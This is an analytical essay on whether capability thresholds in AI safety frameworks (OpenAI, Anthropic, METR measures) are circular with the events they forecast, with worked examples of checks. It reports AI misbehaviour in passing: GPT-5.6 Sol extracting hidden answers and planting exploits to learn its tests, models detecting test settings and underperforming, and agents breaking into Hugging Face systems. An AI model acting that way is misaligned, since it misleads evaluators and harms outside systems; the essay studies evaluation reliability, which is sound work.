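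A simple rule shows why a developer might still act. Suppose that missing a dangerous model costs 99 times as much as adding safeguards to a harmless one. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, safeguards are worthwhile when

99 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is above 1%. If a developer's estimates were all just above this line, about 99 in every 100 of its precautionary ratings would concern harmless models, and each would still have been a sensible decision.

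The rating therefore means that OpenAI's suspicion was strong enough to justify safeguards. Someone who used such ratings to list models with dangerous biological abilities would be counting decisions to apply safeguards, not confirmed abilities. The same problem arises when researchers date banking crises by the rescues that followed.

### Astra's path to Critical

The cybersecurity rating of GPT-6 Astra began in the same way but became more definite over 25 days. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in the model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from several days of internal evaluations and from expert assessments.

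On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra as its first model at that level.

The same company issued both the warning in early August and the rating on 1 September, about the same model and under the same framework. If the rating rested mainly on further evaluations of the kind behind the warning, the forecast succeeded in roughly the way that a troponin test in an ambulance predicts a diagnosis based on troponin tests in hospital. The rating could confirm the warning only to the extent that it drew on new evidence, such as working exploits that outside software makers had verified.

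The expert assessments are the part of the August evidence most likely to have been independent, but how independent they were depends on what the experts had seen. Experts who examined Astra's work without knowing its scores would add much more information than experts who started from the evaluation results.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People can establish this kind of harm without a test score. But in its August post, OpenAI treats the incident and the evidence about Astra as separate developments, so the incident can't confirm the rating. Even if Astra had been responsible, people could still disagree about whether the target was well defended and the method new, as one part of the Critical definition requires.

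Astra's rating may well have been correct. A model that finds serious flaws in real, well-defended software during testing has come close to demonstrating the capability the threshold describes, so the cyber rating has better support than the biological one. But the dates of OpenAI's statements don't show how far ahead its tests can warn of a crossing, or how often they miss one.

### A laboratory trial with a separate outcome

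In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues measured what novices achieved in the laboratory, which is much closer to the biological harm than how well a model answers questions. They randomly assigned 153 participants to work either with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. The tasks were harmless, but together they represented the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code.

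In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. Because so few people succeeded, a simple calculation from these counts gives a wide range for the true completion rate with AI, from about a fifth of the rate without it to nearly three times that rate. The trial would have needed roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

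A secondary analysis added after the trial used the individual tasks, which provided more data. It estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made people anywhere from a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely to succeed, though the best estimate is a modest benefit.

The trial suggests that good answers to biology questions don't easily turn into laboratory success, which is a reason to doubt that a high test score alone means a novice could build a weapon. But it doesn't show that the precautionary ratings of 2025 were mistaken. OpenAI had claimed only that it couldn't rule out meaningful help from ChatGPT agent, and the trial's interval doesn't rule it out either. Because the framework gives no figure for "meaningful", even a precise estimate of 1.4 wouldn't settle whether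 OpenAI was right.

OpenAI's threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while the trial's control group could use the internet of 2025. The trial also left out steps that an attack would require, such as obtaining restricted materials, avoiding detection and releasing the pathogen.

The trial tested one group of people with one generation of models, so its result is even weaker evidence about the other thresholds. It neither validates nor refutes a threshold that concerns other people or newer models. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. Such a team might gain much more from a model than a beginner who is still learning to grow cells, or it might gain less because it already has the skills. Later models may also help more than those of mid-2025.

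### The case for a deliberately cautious trigger

Designers of these frameworks can reply that a capability threshold may serve as a rule for when to add protection, and that it was never promised as a forecast. A smoke detector that goes off when someone burns toast is still useful, provided that it also goes off in a fire. On this view, a precautionary rating doesn't have to show that a model is dangerous, because a developer who waits for proof of harm may act too late.

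Crossing a threshold can be a reason to prepare without being a sign that disaster is close, which is a good answer to the complaint that most ratings may be false alarms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold for automated AI research by July, yet agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

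However, the reply works only if the tests rarely miss a dangerous model. In the invented example, a cautious developer could accept the 22 false alarms, but the two missed models would be released without the extra safeguards. The developers in that example could not measure their test's sensitivity because they never re-examined the models it had cleared.

Sensitivity is also hard to establish when dangerous models are rare. A researcher would have to see a test catch about 29 dangerous models in a row to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten. No one has 29 models that independent evidence has shown can, say, help novices build weapons.

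The indirect evidence gives some reason for concern. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A model that performs worse when it detects a test could pass a warning test despite having the ability the test is meant to detect.

Testers can also miss some of what a model can do. In a review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The company thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models.

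The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a safety buffer, so that a model could grow about sixfold in scale after passing a test without reaching the danger level. Anthropic later found that it couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence and dropped the figure from its requirements. A lower alert level makes it less likely that a test will miss a dangerous model, but without a reliable buffer nobody can say how low to set it.

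A developer could avoid almost all misses by treating every new model as dangerous. That may become the right policy, but the tests would then have no effect on the developer's decisions, just as an indicator has no effect on a regulator who always acts. Developers seem to be moving toward this policy for some risks. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automating AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements that were more subjective than it would like.

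Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This kept the company's response separate from its record of what it believed, so someone who later discovers what Opus 4.6 could do will be able to check that judgement. If Anthropic had declared a crossing merely to justify the report, its actual estimate of the model's abilities would be harder to recover.

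### How pause commitments have changed

The earliest frameworks tied the threshold to a firm commitment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

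Other companies left themselves more discretion. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing, and that it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Several also measured their own risk relative to competitors' models, which could lower standards across the industry.

Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It reasons that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

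The commitments to delay now depend partly on competitors. All of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
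- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Outside these two situations, a delay is optional. Anthropic clarified in an April 2026 revision that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it says in the current version that it would strongly consider doing so.

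Critics see this as a retreat. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, that the new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when a company can't show that the risk is under control. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account, that the company could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. The old promise was therefore less binding than it sounded. Still, a company damages its reputation when it breaks a clear public promise, and the new policy promises less.

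The change also makes pauses a less reliable sign of danger. If a developer is more willing to delay dangerous models when it leads the industry, a researcher who counts delays will wrongly conclude that the leader's models are more dangerous. Deposit insurance seemed to cause banking crises in much the same way.

AI companies have recently paused or delayed training for different reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks while dealing with the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that the company had acted "proactively".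 He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, although he recommended 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). These steps came less than three weeks after the company declared, based on expected future models, that its threshold for automated AI research had been met (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The delay to training seems to have been useful in itself, since it freed staff for security work, and Amodei said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. But the delay was a management decision about a model that did not yet exist, and a test that "predicted" the delay would have been predicting that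 decision.

Amodei has also proposed legislation that would take part of the decision away from developers. Under the plan, as described in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models, and regulators could block a release or even internal use if they judged the risk unacceptable. An outside tester has less reason than the developer to avoid declaring a threshold crossed, but the circularity would remain if the tester based that declaration on the same warning tests.

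## Measures that both define and forecast AI-driven acceleration

Outside testers of the kind Amodei proposes would probably find the threshold for automated AI research the hardest to judge independently. Faster progress in AI shows up mostly as test scores that rise faster, so the same scores can be used both to predict acceleration and to confirm that it has happened. In biology, by contrast, the predicted harm is an attack, which is clearly different from a score on a biology test.

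AI systems already do part of the work of building new AI systems, and each better model can do more of it, so the next one may arrive sooner. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps to build its successor. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites interview-based research estimating that progress could speed up by a factor of 2 to 20. The recorded event here is a large enough speed-up, which could lead to harm if dangerous abilities arrive before the protections against them.

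### How developers define acceleration

Anthropic sets its threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development and to have made its models harder to steal.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it meets either of two criteria. The first, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, is a research agent better than human scientists. The second, which it calls a lagging indicator, is a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

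OpenAI has therefore written an early warning into the definition of the event. This makes sense as a cautious safety rule, but it means nobody can use the list of Critical crossings to find out whether superhuman research agents lead to fivefold progress, because any such agent counts as a crossing by itself.

The two companies also set different speed thresholds. If AI made research three times as fast, it would pass Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

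### The capability index in Anthropic's system cards

To measure how fast AI is improving, Anthropic needs a scale for comparing models released years apart. The research group Epoch AI built one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic's own version is the AECI. Dividing the index's recent yearly gain by its earlier yearly gain gives a ratio, and a ratio of 2 means the index now rises as much in one year as it used to in two.

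One strong model can move this ratio a long way. When Anthropic analysed Claude Opus 4.7 in the spring of 2026, it put the earlier trend at about 13.6 points a year and placed another model, Claude Mythos Preview, about 5.8 points above the trend line. Suppose nothing else changed and the index made only that one jump:

| Period measured | Gain on the old trend | Gain including the jump | Ratio |
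|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.8 | 12.6 | 1.85 |
| 12 months | 13.6 | 19.4 | 1.43 |
| 24 months | 27.2 | 33.0 | 1.21 |

An analyst might take the jump as a warning, then check it against growth over a year that includes the jump. The jump alone would supply 43% of the extra points needed for a doubling. A flood warning has the same problem if it uses today's reading to predict a flood defined by a week's average that includes that reading. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd urged caution about Mythos for the related reason that it was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute.

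In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document published with the model, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research staff and did not cross the threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". It described the model's research abilities as comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi objected that models had already reached the top of the autonomy tests, so Anthropic had to rely on impressions. He also noted that the AECI supported the comparison with Mythos 5. If Anthropic had misjudged Mythos 5, it would have repeated the mistake with Opus 5.

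### METR's investigation

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes their finding that the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated a doubling on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

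The result depends on which models are included. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in its card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. With only the public models, thezvi concedes, a reader could still see one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Including the three unreleased models makes a single lucky jump a much less likely explanation.

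METR also warned that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If the normal earlier rate was 20% higher than the measured one, the 1.9 figure falls to about 1.6. But METR thought the figure could prove too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. METR had such evidence, including data on training efficiency and computing power, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outside readers still have to rely mostly on the index.

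### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Whether the threshold has been crossed can depend on that share. At a pace of 1.9 times the old rate, the increase is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI by itself would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. At the same 80% share, the measured pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate for AI alone to double the old rate.

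Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had probably already crossed the threshold. The same figures could support her conclusion if all of the acceleration counts, or if the true figure lies in the upper part of the range. Anthropic had said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

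The 80% comes partly from ruling out other causes. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. A weakness of this reasoning is that any error in the index becomes part of the unexplained acceleration. If Anthropic's models had become unusually good at the kinds of task in the index, the apparent speed-up would be too large, and some of the excess could be credited to AI.

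Staff estimates are supposed to provide a separate check. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

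In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey in its review of the February risk report, objecting to the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. A threshold that requires AI to replace researchers could miss a doubling achieved by people with very good assistants, which is closer to what METR found in October.

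Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In the statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

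In November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on models it expected to have. The declaration may have been correct, but a declaration that requires only a forecast isn't evidence that the forecast was right. Checking the forecast would still require measuring the acceleration after the expected models were in use.

### METR's time horizon

Forecasters often prefer a different measure, METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has a model attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A 50% horizon of two hours means the model has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. Some forecasters use the stricter 80% horizon, which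 is shorter.

Because the unit is human working time, the scale can cover very weak and very strong models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR first combined three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps that take a second to research problems that take experts eight hours. But the number depends on which tasks METR picks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on certain software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's set. The author had expected a factor of about 4.

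### The AI Futures forecast of April 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the time horizon to predict when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone. It defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition doesn't include a time horizon, but to date the milestone, the forecasters had to estimate what horizon such a system would need. Their model then used that estimate as the threshold for reaching the milestone.

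In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. He changed two relevant assumptions, cutting the doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to 4 and lowering the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one.

If the horizon doubles steadily every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by

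log₂(3) × 4 ≈ 6.3 months

This holds wherever the trend began, because going from one year to three always takes the same number of doublings. The value of the faster doubling, however, depends on the starting point. The next table gives the time until the requirement is met, assuming an 80% horizon of one hour today and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
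|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 69 months | 50 months |
| 1 year | 60 months | 44 months |

Lowering the requirement saves six or nine months out of a total of 25, depending on which change comes first. That part requires no new measurement.

The forecasters' own model allows the horizon to grow faster than steady doubling as AI improves, and it includes the effect of AI on AI research. The final doublings take less time, so dropping some of them saves less. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the system would reach a one-year horizon after about 27 months, and lowering the requirement from three years to one would save only about two months. An estimate of six months is therefore probably too high for Kokotajlo's actual forecast.

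His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland shortened his doubling time to 4.5 months, and the update lists no change in his required horizon. New data and a faster trend can evidently produce a shift of this size without a shorter required horizon.

Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, and that model's measured horizon was also among the new data behind the faster trend. The published explanation is too short to show what impressed him. If it was the measured horizon, he counted the same evidence twice, as progress toward the requirement and as a reason to lower it. If it was the model's usefulness in ordinary work, he had new information about how useful a model with a given horizon is, and updating both the trend and the requirement was reasonable.

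The forecasters disagree about how long a horizon an automated coder needs, for reasons that are hard to test. In a reply to a reader, a colleague of Kokotajlo's at AI Futures Project mentioned Kokotajlo's argument that the horizon need only be long enough for the coder's abilities to keep growing ahead of its tasks, and added that he didn't feel he fully understood this.

The group later came to rely mostly on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI, partly because it was unsure whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Uplift is easier to connect to the event because it is closer to the definition. A company that would sooner lose all its engineers than its AI must be getting an enormous uplift. Uplift should therefore forecast the recorded event better, but an accurate forecast based on it would be weaker evidence that the forecasters understand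 anything beyond coding, such as whether faster coding will speed up the rest of AI research.

### When the scoring rule decides

METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a horizon can depend on the rules for marking a task. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about the tests it would face. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

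| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. At a four-month doubling time, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals at least 18 months of progress. If a company had set a threshold at 40 hours, roughly a working week, the model would have crossed it under two rules but not under METR's usual one.

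METR counts cheating attempts as failures. This is the natural rule for measuring what a model can do without cheating, because a model that gets the answer by cheating hasn't shown that it can do the task. But finding a flaw in a test environment takes skill, and some of these models might have solved the task if cheating had been impossible, so the rule may understate what they can do. Discarding the attempts avoids scoring them either way, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a long time horizon.

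METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The benchmark scores are separate evidence, although OpenAI supplied them. The trend is a poor guide to this question because an acceleration is a departure from the trend. Using it to fill a gap in the measurements therefore tends to lead to the conclusion that nothing unusual has happened.

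### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic has also published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and engineering its own models do. The index doesn't use test scores. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

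The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then researched how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

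Over the same months, Anthropic's estimates of acceleration stayed lower and changed less. In July and August, the company judged that it had not reached its threshold of twofold acceleration, and thezvi puts the estimate in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.5 times or more.

The index may be early. Research that Claude led in August goes into models that Anthropic trains and tests later, so its effect on the AECI should take months to appear. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates the index to Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly to near-full automation by the end of that year. If so, the doubling was missing in September because too little time had passed since the warning.

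Alternatively, the index measures who does the work, which may be only weakly related to how fast models improve. Suppose its percentages were shares of working time, with each task waiting for the one before. Even if Claude finished its 26% instantly, research would go only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. AI assistance with the other tasks could matter more. If Claude did the 26% ten times as fast and its help made another 64% go 1.5 times as fast, the overall factor would be 1.8. If no work were at AL4 and the full 90% went 1.5 times as fast, the factor would be 1.4. So the index could rise from zero to 26% while research became only about a quarter faster.

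The timing also counts against the simplest early-warning reading. The AECI began to climb faster around October 2025, but the index was still below 1% in February. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the early acceleration, and Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. The index might therefore still lead the part of the acceleration caused by AI, but six months of readings from one company can't establish this, particularly since METR was told in the autumn that AI was still helping mainly as an assistant.

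Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. If the Claude model producing the ratings overestimates what other Claude models contributed, the index would rise with no change in the research. The sample of tasks could also raise it. If staff take on more of the tasks Claude makes easy, those tasks make up more of the records, and Claude's share rises even if people still do all the difficult work that determines how good the next model is.

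### Measuring productivity directly

Code output offers another way in. In a July estimate for Anthropic, METR (2026) started from an eightfold increase in the code its contributors produced. The researcher assumed that people divide their time between coding and other work, and shift toward whichever is now more productive. In the simplest case of that model, where the share of time spent on coding stays constant, the overall productivity gain is

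U = 8^β

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If it was 20%, eight times as much code makes a researcher about 1.5 times as productive. If it was 40%, the gain is 2.3 times. This calculation avoids benchmark scores, but it treats the extra code as being as valuable as the old, and a more productive researcher may still have to wait for computers to run experiments.

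Surveys give similar numbers, but it is less clear what they mean. In a METR survey of AI users, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR (2026) doubted the size of these estimates. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

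A randomized experiment should be better than either, because it compares the time people take on similar tasks with and without AI. METR had been running one with software developers, but reported in February that the results had become unreliable (METR, 2026). More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who stayed were probably the ones who benefited least from it, so the measured speed-up was likely too low, and this bias is likely to grow as AI improves. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

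## How to detect circularity and design around it

Most checks for circularity need no new data, so it makes sense to start with those. This section applies each check to an invented trigger to show how the accuracy figures change.

Suppose an AI company gives its staff 400 model versions over several years. For the first two weeks after each release, it calculates a daily warning score from the model's marks on a hacking test and the number of blocked network requests in its logs. A score above 60 is an alarm. The company doesn't act on alarms yet, because it first wants to know whether they work, but its security team can see the scores. Over the next six weeks, the company records a "loss of control" if at least one of these things happens:

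- the model scores above 75 on a retest with the same hacking tasks
- the security team restricts the model
- the owner of an outside computer system confirms that the model broke into it

The record shows 80 events, 60 of them preceded by an alarm, and 40 false alarms. Sensitivity is therefore 75%, specificity 87.5% and positive predictive value 60%. (No real company would put up with this many incidents, but large numbers keep the arithmetic clear.)

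### Trace every part of the event definition

The researcher first lists every variable and human decision behind the recorded event, including decisions about which cases enter the dataset, then checks whether the indicator contains, influences or reacts to each one. *Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Lu, Platt and Dendukuri, 2025) recommends drawing such links as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects and a shaded circle for a condition that nobody can observe directly. Any link between indicator and event that bypasses the harm is suspect. In the example, the retest repeats part of the indicator, and the security team may restrict a model because of its score. Only the confirmed break-in seems free of both problems.

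Kohn and colleagues describe a study with a selection problem. All 1,366 children in it had had their appendix removed. Pain in the lower right abdomen was present in 96% of those with appendicitis and 95% of those without. The pain looked useless as a sign of appendicitis because surgeons had rarely operated on children who didn't have it.

Tracing requires little more than careful reading, unless the indicator's formula is secret. It finds documented overlaps, but it can't show how much they matter, and it misses undocumented habits.

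### Remove the shared component and test again

The next check removes the shared component from the event definition and leaves the indicator unchanged. In the example, 30 versions counted as events only because of the retest, and 28 of them had an alarm. Without the retest, 50 events remain, 32 of them preceded by an alarm. Sensitivity falls to 64% and positive predictive value to 32%.

The researcher then restores the original definition and removes the component from the indicator. Suppose the blocked requests alone, with the threshold again set to produce 100 alarms, catch 34 of the 80 events. Random alarms would catch about 20, so this half of the score has some predictive value on its own.

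Neither result measures the circularity exactly. The hacking test may also carry real information about danger, as troponin did in the HEART score, and removing a component from the event's definition can make that definition a worse standard. The check also misses circularity from closely related components that stay in the definition. The check is easy to run if the dataset stores each component separately, but many datasets record only the final yes-or-no outcome.

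### Compare with a persistence baseline

In the example, the persistence baseline is the hacking-test mark by itself. It has to be tested on the same 400 versions and produce the same number of alarms as the full score, because a difference in cases can easily affect the results more than a difference between forecasts. The full score catches 60 of the 80 events. If the mark alone catches 58, the blocked requests add almost nothing to predicting the event as the company defined it.

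The comparison takes almost no effort, and it showed that the blood-pressure alarm was little better than the pressure reading already on the screen. But it doesn't detect the circularity here, because both forecasts benefit from the overlap with the retest.

### Discard predictions made after the first response

Suppose the security team usually opens an investigation before it restricts a model, and 16 of the 32 alarms that preceded a restriction or a break-in came only after an investigation had begun. Excluding those 16 lowers sensitivity from 64% to 32%. The same exclusion has to apply to models that had no event, which removes 8 of the 68 false alarms.

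The sepsis alarm performed no better than chance under this check. As in that study, a comparison model that uses no records of the response can help show how much of the drop in performance comes only from having less data early on.

The check requires reliable times for every action, and it discards data. It is too strict if the first action was routine, and too lenient if people were already worried but hadn't done anything that left a record.

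### Use an outcome that other people measured in another way

Having different people measure the indicator and the outcome isn't enough to prevent circularity if they use the same kind of measurement. For example, two hospital laboratories can work separately and still both measure troponin. Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues (2022) explain in *Assessing risk of bias and applicability*, a draft chapter of the Cochrane handbook on medical tests, that a test may appear more accurate than it is when it and its reference standard measure similar aspects of a condition, because they then tend to make the same mistakes.

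The company can use the 24 break-ins that outside owners confirmed. Nine of them followed an alarm that came before any investigation.

| Event and alarms counted | Events | Events caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms followed by an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original definition, all alarms | 80 | 75% | 12.5% | 60% |
| Retest removed, all alarms | 50 | 64% | 19% | 32% |
| Retest removed, only alarms before an investigation | 50 | 32% | 17% | 21% |
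| Confirmed break-ins, only alarms before an investigation | 24 | 38% | 18% | 12% |

The alarm still has some value, since a break-in followed 12% of alarms and happened with only 6% of all versions. But someone who relied on the original record would have expected trouble after 60% of alarms. There were also so few break-ins that the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

Measuring the outcome separately is the most convincing check, but it usually takes the most money or time. It can also miss harm that no outsider noticed, so a model that concealed its harm well would count as safe.

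### Repeat the test under several definitions

A result that holds under only one definition of the event may be a product of that definition. The company could test this by also counting break-in attempts that the owner blocked, or by counting only break-ins in which data was lost. Suppose the broader definition gives 40 events, 14 of them with early alarms, and the narrower one gives 9 events, 3 of them with early alarms. Alarms are then 2.0 times as common before events as in other cases under the broader definition, and 1.8 times under the narrower one. The figure was 2.1 for confirmed break-ins and 6 under the original definition.

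The company should choose the definitions before seeing the results and publish all of them, because otherwise it could report only the most flattering one. It should also fix the alarm threshold in advance to avoid the overfitting seen in the ambulance troponin study. Reitsma and colleagues note that overfitting is a smaller problem in studies with at least 100 people who have the condition and 100 who don't.

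Using several definitions takes little extra work once the data exist, but it can't reveal an overlap that all of them share, as when several lists of banking crises relied on government sources.

### What the appraisal tools ask

Reviewers of medical research use checklists that cover part of this procedure. With QUADAS-2, the tool Cochrane recommends for studies of test accuracy, they check the reference standard for possible bias by judging whether it is likely to classify the condition correctly and whether the people interpreting it knew the result of the test under study. Reitsma and colleagues treat incorporation as an extreme form of the second problem. QUADAS-C, an extension for comparing tests, has a separate question on whether the standard incorporates any of them. A standard that includes only one of the tests will favour that test in the comparison.

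The 2019 version of PROBAST, a similar tool for prediction models, included the question "Were predictors excluded from the outcome definition?" and another about whether the people determining the outcome knew the predictors. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), the update for both traditional and AI models, replaces these with one question about whether outcome assessments were made "without use or knowledge of predictor data". The new question still covers incorporation, but a "no" doesn't show whether the predictors were part of the outcome definition or were only known to the assessors.

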